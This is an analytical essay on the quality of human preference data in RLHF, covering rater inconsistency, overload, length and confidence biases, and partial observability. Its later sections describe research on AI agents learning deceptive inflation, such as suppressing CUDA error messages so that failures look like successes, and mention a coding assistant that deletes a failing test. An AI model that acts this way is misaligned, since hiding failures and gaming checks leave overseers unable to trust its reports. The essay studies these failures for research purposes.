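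All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were coded as non-attitudes. This follows largely from the coding, which counted generic content and the lack of any plausible preference as signs of a non-attitude, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as support for their categories. It matters little if a reward model learns nothing useful about greetings, and only four cases involved contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

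The cases were also selected because their scores differed, so they can't show how often people score a repeated response consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The three scores for "Hello" alone would account for three of the 44 pairs. Some repeats may not come from separate occasions, because after the first turn PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model together. Kirk and colleagues concede that slider scores are noisier within each person than rankings. A change in score also need not change which answer a person chooses. Someone who scores an answer 87 on one day and 54 on another would prefer it both times to an answer they score at 30.

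*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids several of these problems, because its retest used pairwise choices and counted every repeated comparison. Two different accounts could explain the 68% self-agreement it found. Raters might lean towards one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time. Or they might have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't help, since both accounts predict that all three answers match 52% of the time. With four answers, the predictions are 41% and 44%, so it would take a large study to distinguish weak preferences from missing ones by repetition alone. The researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models.

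### Seven pairs of harmful prompts

The 673 observations from PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In the other four, which supply 392 of the observations, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for example because it targeted younger children or asked for more graphic cruelty. A 15-point gap between a rater's scores for these prompts may only show that the rater noticed the difference. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations.

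The 31 observations in which raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher are more informative, as are the results for the three equivalent pairs.

| Pair judged equivalent | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
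| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individual raters were about equally erratic on the app and the reactor, and one person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. When averaged across raters, the swings almost cancelled on the app prompts, leaving a difference of 1.1 points, but they left a difference of 14.9 points on the reactor prompts. Adding more raters from the same population would not remove that difference. Instability within raters is therefore a poor predictor of whether pooling will work, which depends on whether the wording pushes most people in the same direction.

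Even the reactor result depends on one researcher's judgement that the two prompts ask for the same thing. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions into the final set. If the two reactor prompts are versions of one original, they were meant to differ in harm, and the raters may have noticed the difference. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues tested two pairs of equivalent prompts and found a statistically significant shift on one, but it had only 15 participants.

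### Stricter raters and reversed verdicts

Random inconsistency would leave average ratings unchanged, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters also judge harm differently. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

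A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores were more consistent within a theme than chance would produce. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

This ratio doesn't measure whether raters would give the same item the same score twice. A theme about firearms might contain a question about background checks and a request for illegal weapons. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme because they told the two apart, while a rater who gives both 90 looks more consistent. Strict raters who score almost everything in a theme near 100 also have a low variance there. The correlation could arise even if permissive raters judged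 more carefully.

The 13-point gap also doesn't show which half is right, because the dataset has no reference judgement for harm. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while male, liberal or more educated raters gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Still, some permissive ratings presumably reflect raters' values, and a filter that favours strict raters would remove some of those ratings along with the noise.

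Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their counts support only 11.3%. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score passed 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure is close to the sum of both counts, 28 of 150 or 18.7%. That sum would not measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters, because 11 of the changes came from removing the more consistent ones.

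Some verdicts would reverse even if raters were dropped at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a few points can decide a vote. To attribute the reversals to inconsistency, one would need to know how many verdicts reverse after dropping a random half of the raters.

### Other explanations for the inconsistency

The simplest alternative explanation is inattention. A person who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 may have moved the slider without thinking, and clearer tasks or better screening might solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases, and that it varies with content and wording. This makes pure carelessness unlikely, but attention can lapse on dull items and return for an attention check. They cannot rule this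 out with their coding, because they infer the rater's state of mind from the content and the scores.

Alternatively, a developer can model the structure in the errors by extending the Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but reply that a missing preference, a preference that depends on framing and a misread question need different treatment, and a single noise term would not distinguish them. They add that standard noise models work poorly when inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements. However, the evidence for that lean comes from the inconsistency ratio, and a richer model could include a tendency to be strict or permissive.

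Defenders of current practice can also cite the stability of pooled labels, which is often very high, but stability doesn't show that the labels reflect what people value. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertisements in AI responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled as such and 0.966 when they weren't. Averages can be this stable even if individual raters waver a good deal. But a cue that influences most people would appear in both halves, so comparing the halves wouldn't reveal it.

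Ghafouri and colleagues similarly answer the claim that pooling is good enough in practice by arguing that errors tied to wording or context may survive averaging. They accept that nobody knows how common these errors are in the datasets developers use, or how much they affect the resulting models. They propose repeating items within rating tasks to find out, and leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters or giving their labels less weight would produce a better reward model.

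## How raters judge when there is too much to read

A rater comparing two long answers may have time to read them but not to check them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), volunteers compared paragraph-long answers to questions on subjects such as history and biology, and reported spending about two minutes on each pair. Answers from the researchers' system averaged 187 words. Two answers of that length take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed, which leaves about half a minute for checking facts and choosing.

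Most of the volunteers were computer science graduate students. They said unfamiliar topics made it hard to tell whether an answer was correct, even though they could consult Wikipedia. They still noticed large differences. In one comparison, they preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

Some raters work much faster than others. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports median times of 108 to 418 seconds per pair for raters who read two stories of about 500 words each and scored them on six qualities. At a typical reading speed, 1,000 words take about 250 seconds. The researchers kept the labels of one unusually fast rater, partly because the rater was a professional reader and partly because the rater's pace stayed steady. The steady pace is evidence that the rater did not rush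 more over time, but it does not rule out skimming throughout.

### From too many claims to a quick choice

Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two 400-word answers about claiming a tax refund. Each answer makes 12 factual claims, and one of the 24 is false. Reading both answers takes three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves time to look up two claims at 50 seconds each. The rater has about an 8% chance (2 in 24) of checking the false one. Having more to read or check than time and attention allow is called information overload.

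The rater still has to pick an answer. There isn't enough time to settle which one is more accurate, so the rater may answer an easier question, such as which one looks more thorough. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. If the rater picks the longer answer whenever no error turns up, the rater is always right when the error is in the shorter answer, but only 8% of the time when it is in the longer one. With time to check 12 claims instead of two, that 8% would rise to 50%.

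Raters may also stop reading early. In 1956 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for taking the first option that meets a standard, instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing rater already has both answers, so they apply the standard to the evidence and read only until one answer seems far enough ahead. If one answer opens weakly, the rater may choose the other before reaching a serious mistake near its end.

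John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson treated such shortcuts as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. To weigh two answers fully on six criteria, a rater needs 12 judgements and a way to combine them. A rater who starts with the most important criterion needs only two judgements, and moves to the next criterion only if there is a tie. Payne and colleagues studied this trade-off by asking people to choose between gambles under time limits. People mainly worked faster under moderate pressure, but under severe pressure they also ignored some of the information and compared the gambles one feature at a time. Such shortcuts can be sensible, because in the researchers' simulations a simple rule often picked a better option than a full weighing that ran out of time.

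### Where raters stop reading

Two studies from 2025 recorded what people read while they compared AI responses. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. The website blurred the text, and participants revealed it by moving the mouse. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

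This fits Simon's account, since people seem to have decided partway through. Stopping early isn't necessarily careless, because someone who has already seen that a response doesn't answer the question gains little by finishing it.

Skimming didn't reduce agreement. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Raters who disagreed were also slightly slower, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both results suggest that selective reading does little harm, but they don't show that the raters judged correctly, because two raters who both stop before a false claim in the last paragraph will also agree.

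The task was also fairly light. de Langis and colleagues left out the longest 10% of items, and the prompt and both responses together averaged 356 words. Participants were told to read carefully, and each judged only ten pairs.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory and found that they read preferred and rejected responses differently. Participants could decline up to 15 prompts they felt unqualified to judge, which removed one of the difficulties Krishna's volunteers described. The researchers also chose the two most contrasting responses to each prompt, which probably made judging easier than usual.

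### Length and formatting

Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, because they often contain more useful detail. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji separated length from accuracy by having GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions and editing the answers where needed. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long. Some contained factual errors, and one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Others had correct facts but poor spelling or grammar.

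The researchers turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The 377 crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The 20 "experts" held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the topics. They took about two minutes per pair.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
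|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one. Their ratings imply that the wrong answer would score 58% against the correct one, while the experts' ratings imply that the correct answer would score 69%. Wu and Aji conclude that human judges prefer answers with factual errors to answers with poor grammar. Among 100-word answers, however, the experts preferred the factually wrong answer only when it had a single minor error, and they rated an answer with poor grammar far above one with major errors.

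Across all 12 kinds of answer, the crowdworkers' ratings ran from 921 to 1091 (926 to 1086 in the paper's text) and the experts' from 832 to 1162. The best kind of answer would therefore score 73% against the worst with crowdworkers and 87% with experts. Wu and Aji attribute the narrow range to indecision and weak fact-checking. Random mistakes would also narrow the range, but they wouldn't put a long wrong answer above a short correct one, so crowdworkers must have missed many of the errors or cared more about the extra detail. The experts' figures are less precise because they come from only 200 comparisons, or about 33 for each kind of answer.

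Length had a smaller effect in India. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), three people judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Both the human raters and a GPT-4 judge tended to pick the longer answer, the humans slightly more so. GPT-4 picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it had 40 to 100 more words. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish. People therefore weren't choosing by length alone, and some longer answers may have won because they were better, since the study didn't hold quality constant.

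The evidence on formatting is weaker. After looking through some cases, Watts and colleagues remarked that people liked good formatting, everyday language and examples. But they didn't show raters the same text with and without formatting, so they couldn't measure the effect of formatting alone.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

A confident tone can make a false claim harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first looked at which errors lower a response's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then ran a regression to predict the scores from the error marks.

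Six error types lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The other four types each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the regression provides little evidence about their effects. The effect of factual errors may look small partly because raters marked them unreliably. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.64 on factual errors and 0.94 on refusals, and mistakes in the first group's marks would make the estimated effect of real errors too small.

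Asking raters directly about accuracy didn't solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence their judgement of each criterion.

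Next, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers then marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

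This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers set the tone themselves. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but that could also arise if good answers sound more confident. The main weakness is that the researchers who checked the facts to provide the reference judgement could see each answer's tone and had a hypothesis about it. They concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

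Raters are also more likely to choose responses that match the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found this in a 2023 analysis of existing preference labels, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes. Agreement is a reasonable cue when the user is right, and it is easier to recognise than truth because the rater only has to compare the response with the prompt.

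### When a simple rule is good enough

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often judge better by using less information. In 1999 he, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared several decision methods on 20 datasets, in tasks such as guessing which of two cities has more people. One method, take-the-best, checks the most reliable clue first and stops as soon as a clue separates the two options. Another, multiple regression, weighs all the clues together. On cases not used to fit either method, take-the-best was right 71% of the time using an average of 2.4 clues, while regression was right 68% of the time using 7.7. Regression did worse because it had more weights to set and partly fitted chance patterns in its sample.

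The same can be true of raters if the cue they rely on is correlated with quality. In the tax example, suppose the shorter answer contains the error 80% of the time. A rater who checks two claims and otherwise picks the longer answer is then right 82% of the time. If the shorter answer contains the error only 20% of the time, the same rater is right 27% of the time. A hurried rater can therefore be right about most of one set of responses and wrong about most of another while using the same method.

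Hosking and colleagues found in their own check that answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors, so complexity would have been a useful cue. But crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with it. The crowdworkers were instead influenced by how confident an answer sounded, which misled them. Confidence may be a fair guide among people who speak firmly only when they know a subject, but in this experiment a hidden instruction determined how confident the answers sounded.

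Take-the-best also ranked its clues using past cases with known answers, which raters usually lack. A rater who prefers confident responses may never learn how often those responses were wrong, and so has little chance to correct the habit.

### Whether load causes the shortcuts

Most of this evidence shows that raters use a cue such as length, but not that they use it because they have too much to read. A person with unlimited time might still prefer longer answers. GPT-4 doesn't get tired, yet it had the strongest preference for length of all the judges in Wu and Aji's experiment. It may have learned this from human labels, but the result is still a reason not to treat a preference for length as a sign of overload.

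If overload makes raters give factual errors less weight, errors should lower ratings less when raters have more to read or less time. Wu and Aji's data allow a rough test. Major errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings by 33 points for 50-word answers and 66 for 100-word answers. They lowered experts' ratings by 197 and 270 points. Both penalties rose with length, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. But even 100 words is little to read, and the longer answers may have described the false advice in more detail.

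The evidence on time is no clearer. The experts punished errors more than the crowdworkers did, but the two groups also differed in education and probably in motivation. The raters in India took about five minutes per item and still showed some preference for length. They said comparing two answers was easier than scoring one because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect in detail, which is similar to the trade-off Payne and colleagues described. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two outputs at a time because they expected five to be overwhelming, but they didn't test this.

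Few experiments appear to vary the load on raters, even in 2025 and 2026. In both reading studies, people did a single version of the task. A direct test would plant the same false claim in the same answer, then randomly vary whether raters get one minute or five, or whether a few hundred words of correct text are added around the claim. Without such tests, the causal argument depends mostly on research into other choices, such as those between gambles that Payne and colleagues studied. That research makes it plausible that overload increases the use of shortcuts, but doesn't show by how much.

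### Fatigue, pay and distress

Raters might rely more on shortcuts as a shift goes on. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that label quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people chose between two responses, and by 0.03 per hour when they used the researchers' method. Each group had only five raters, too few to separate the effect of the method from differences between people.

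*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Their runs of identical labels grew from an average length of about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The raters may have started repeating labels without thinking, but a series of similar texts would also produce longer runs.

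There are few estimates of how much fatigue affects raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models raters who get tired, but reports finding no published values for how much fatigue affects performance in particular tasks. In one example, it assumes that performance drops by 2% at each fatigue threshold.

Pay could also matter, because raters who are paid per item earn more per hour by working faster. De Langis and colleagues paid participants $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and Watts and colleagues paid 10 rupees per item, a rate they describe as several times India's minimum wage. Neither team varied the pay, so their results can't show how it affects the labels.

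Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain changes what raters prefer as well as how carefully they read. They suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. They cite reports of precarious contracts, heavy workloads and repeated exposure to violent material among content moderators, but acknowledge that there is much less public evidence about people who compare AI responses. These raters could be distressed because they also work as moderators, or because they compare responses to prompts about abuse or self-harm.

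They argue that such a bias could survive pooling. If a share f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing one response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward difference. More labels from the same workforce wouldn't remove the shift, as with any bias that raters share. These values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity for preference labels.

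One testable prediction of the hypothesis is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to disturbing content. Only companies could check this, using their own records. Preferences that stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and AI models, would count against the hypothesis.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run, comparing models' responses to 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure, for example, how early a response offers validation and the ratio of validation to advice. Their planned pilot uses versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, from three stages of training. GPT-4o rated new comparisons used to train that model, so the pilot could test the measurements but not the effect of distress on human raters.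 Testing that effect would require records on individual raters or an experiment comparing labels made under neutral and stressful conditions. The experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

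## What happens when raters cannot see what matters

A careful rater with plenty of time can still choose the wrong response if they can't see the deciding evidence. Suppose two coding assistants each report that they fixed a bug and that every test passed, but one deleted the failing test. If a rater could open the test log but skipped the line about the deletion, more time or training might prevent the next mistake. Extra time wouldn't help a rater who never had the log, because their reasoning wasn't at fault.

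The second rater has only partial observation, which means seeing only part of what the AI did or what resulted from it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT users who rated answers without seeing the web pages the model had read. They expect such gaps to widen as AI systems do more of their work in the background. They analyze mathematically what RLHF does under these conditions.

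### Choosing by what seems to have happened

In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and sees the full state of its environment at every step. The rater sees only observations, such as a log. Different courses of events can produce the same log, so the rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each of them. Every course of events has a true return, the sum of the rewards for the states the agent passed through. The rater averages these returns according to the belief. The result is the apparent return, and the rater compares two logs by it:

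P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent return of A − apparent return of B)))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the rater picks the log with the higher apparent return. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and at high values the rater almost always picks that log. Apart from β, the formula is Bradley–Terry with apparent return in place of reward.

A developer who trains a reward model in the usual way assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited labels the reward model learns the apparent return. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever looks best to the rater. For any single run, they define two errors:

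overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

They then compare the trained policy with the truly best policy. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both with his childhood chores. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room while his parents try to watch television, so that they see him working, is overjustification.

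Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the truly best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In every run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return, so the same holds for averages over many runs. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, so its average overestimation error must be higher than the truly best policy's, or its average underestimation error must be lower. Higher overestimation together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower true return is overjustification.

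The same algebra works for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, so it also covers partly optimised policies and best-of-N selection by apparent return. The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how much they reduce true return.

The definitions don't refer to intentions either. Emmons told Filan that his team deliberately left out the agent's internal reasoning. A policy can learn deceptive inflation by trial and error, because runs that hide bad news earn higher scores.

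### The hidden error message

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an option that discards error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, and the rater, who dislikes hidden failures, would value it at −6 instead of −5.

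If the log confirms that the drivers were installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers (a return of 1) or hid a failed CUDA installation (a return of −5). A rater who thinks these are equally likely estimates the return as the average, −2. A failure shown in the log has a return of −4, so the rater prefers the log that doesn't mention CUDA. The averages below assume that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

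| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third policy, which shows deceptive inflation and has an average overestimation error of 1.5. It does so even though the rater suspects a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs. If the rater suspected 80% of them, a silent log would be worth −3.8, which is still more than an honest error message. The agent starts logging errors only when the rater suspects more than five in six silent logs, or about 83%.

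High suspicion causes a different failure if CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping is then best, with a true return of 1, compared with −2.5 for trying openly. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure estimates the return of the silent log at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which usually fails but shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This failure, called overjustification, lowers the true return by 3.5.

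Making the rater less suspicious doesn't fix this, because the agent then goes back to hiding errors. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while trying and hiding errors leaves one nine times in ten and a visible success otherwise. Trying and hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping, whatever the rater believes a silent log means.

In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log reports only NumPy errors, so silence means either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which the rater finds annoying. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it with the default log. But if the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, RLHF selects a policy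 that doesn't try, which is 2 units worse than the best policy. If the rater is only 10% confident, RLHF selects the detailed log, which is 0.5 units worse. RLHF switches between these two policies at 30% confidence, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater at any level of confidence.

The policy that doesn't try counts as deceptive inflation, but the paper also classifies it as overjustification in its experiments, because the average underestimation error falls from 0.25 to zero. That name fits loosely, since an agent that skips the job hasn't justified anything in the ordinary sense. Both terms describe changes in the rater's errors, so a developer would still have to examine the behaviour itself.

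Overestimation alone also doesn't show that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the selected action is worse than it looks but still the best available, and others in which it is better than it looks but another action would be even better.

### When the true reward can be recovered

In these examples, the reward model treats apparent return as true return. If the developer knows what the rater saw and what the rater believed on seeing it, each apparent return is an average of true returns with known weights. Working out the true returns then means solving a set of linear equations.

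In the NumPy example, the rater's choices give enough equations to find the value of a successful installation. The rater can't tell from a silent log whether NumPy was installed or never tried, so the log's value is an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. The value of not trying can be found from other logs. The rater's choices between doing nothing and a failed NumPy installation without Python show how much a failure lowers the value. Adding that amount back to the value of "Python installed, NumPy failed" gives the value of stopping after Python. Suppose this is 1, and a rater who is 90% confident of success values the silent log at 5.5. The value x of a successful installation then satisfies 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6.

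In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their rewards, which is 10. A reward of 10 for each case fits the labels, but so does a reward of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off. A policy trained on the second set of rewards would hide errors, even though the developer modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the rater would make the same choices under both sets.

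Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity, and write it as

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here Γ converts rewards for single states into returns for whole runs, and B averages those returns according to the rater's beliefs. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that could come from changing the state rewards and would leave every average unchanged. If the only such change is zero, the labels determine the true return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

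Emmons explained to Filan that recovering the value of each outcome depends on feedback about sufficiently varied mixtures of outcomes. A rater might never be certain that an installation failed, but might think failure 10% likely after one log and impossible after another. The developer can use this difference to separate the value of failure from the value of success. The developer cannot separate the values of two outcomes if the rater's beliefs always contain them in the same proportion.

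The researchers tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they had set. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another that accounted for those beliefs, then computed the best policy for each.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
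| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Doesn't try | Default log (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Long log | Default log (best) |

Modelling the raters' beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA case to luck, because the labels also fit rewards that would have led to a worse policy. They also prove that when the labels leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. The four cases are toy problems with about seven states. To use the method in practice, a developer would first have to find out what real raters believe.

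### A generous picture of the rater

The rater in this model is better than most real raters in several ways. They consider every possible course of events, average the returns correctly, and make random mistakes only in the final choice, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Filan suggested that this was a generous assumption and that the problems arise even so, and Emmons agreed.

Emmons also said that raters could be perfect at interpreting evidence and still lack enough of it. But the paper adds that if the rater reasons perfectly and also knows exactly how the policy behaves, the apparent and true returns match on average, even if the rater observes nothing. The failures therefore occur only when evidence is missing and the rater doesn't know the policy.

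Training can create that second condition. Suppose that half the silent CUDA logs conceal a failure when raters label them, so a belief of 50% is correct. After training, the policy hides every failure, so every silent log it produces conceals one and is worth −5 instead of −2. Raters who knew this would prefer an honest error message, and their new labels would correct the policy. But raters could not tell from the logs that the silent ones now always conceal a failure.

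The model is less informative about overloaded raters. Emmons told Filan that the work was motivated partly by the idea that future AI systems will work out things people can't. If a chess program examines ten times as many positions as its opponent, it has, in effect, information the opponent can't see. One could treat the result of any calculation the rater can't do as an unobserved part of the state. But Emmons cautioned that the paper doesn't establish anything precise about limited reasoning. The formulas allow mistaken beliefs, but they still assume that the rater forms a belief about the whole course of events and averages over it. A rater who stops reading halfway and picks the longer answer may not do this.

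### When only a few raters know

Lang and colleagues model a single rater, but developers pool labels from people who know different things. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a medicine, and 20 of them know that the regulator has withdrawn it. The other 80 reasonably choose the clear, detailed answer that recommends it. The reward model learns to score that answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, because most raters are wrong on this pair for the same reason.

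In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to find the informed minority. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large historic city in that state. Those who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers asked each person to answer and to predict how others would answer. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

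People who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, and even those who said "no" expected most people to say "yes". The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

Weighting votes by confidence can't replace asking people to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a simplified model in which people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Everyone in the model knows what share of people would vote yes if the answer were yes and if it were no, and reasons perfectly from those shares. For Philadelphia, 20 in 21 people would vote yes if it were the capital, and two in three if it weren't. For Columbia, the shares are two in three and one in six.

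| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so any method that uses only these must give both the same answer and get one wrong. Reward models trained on ordinary preference labels receive even less information, because the labels record only the choices.

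In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

The results on art show how pooling votes can discard knowledge that individuals have. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and leaned towards a low price when unsure. A majority vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter, while each voter has only a little of the evidence about the particular work. The surprisingly popular method corrected for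 this by accepting a high price when about 25% voted for it. Similarly, if raters all assume that longer answers are better, that assumption could outweigh their evidence about a particular answer.

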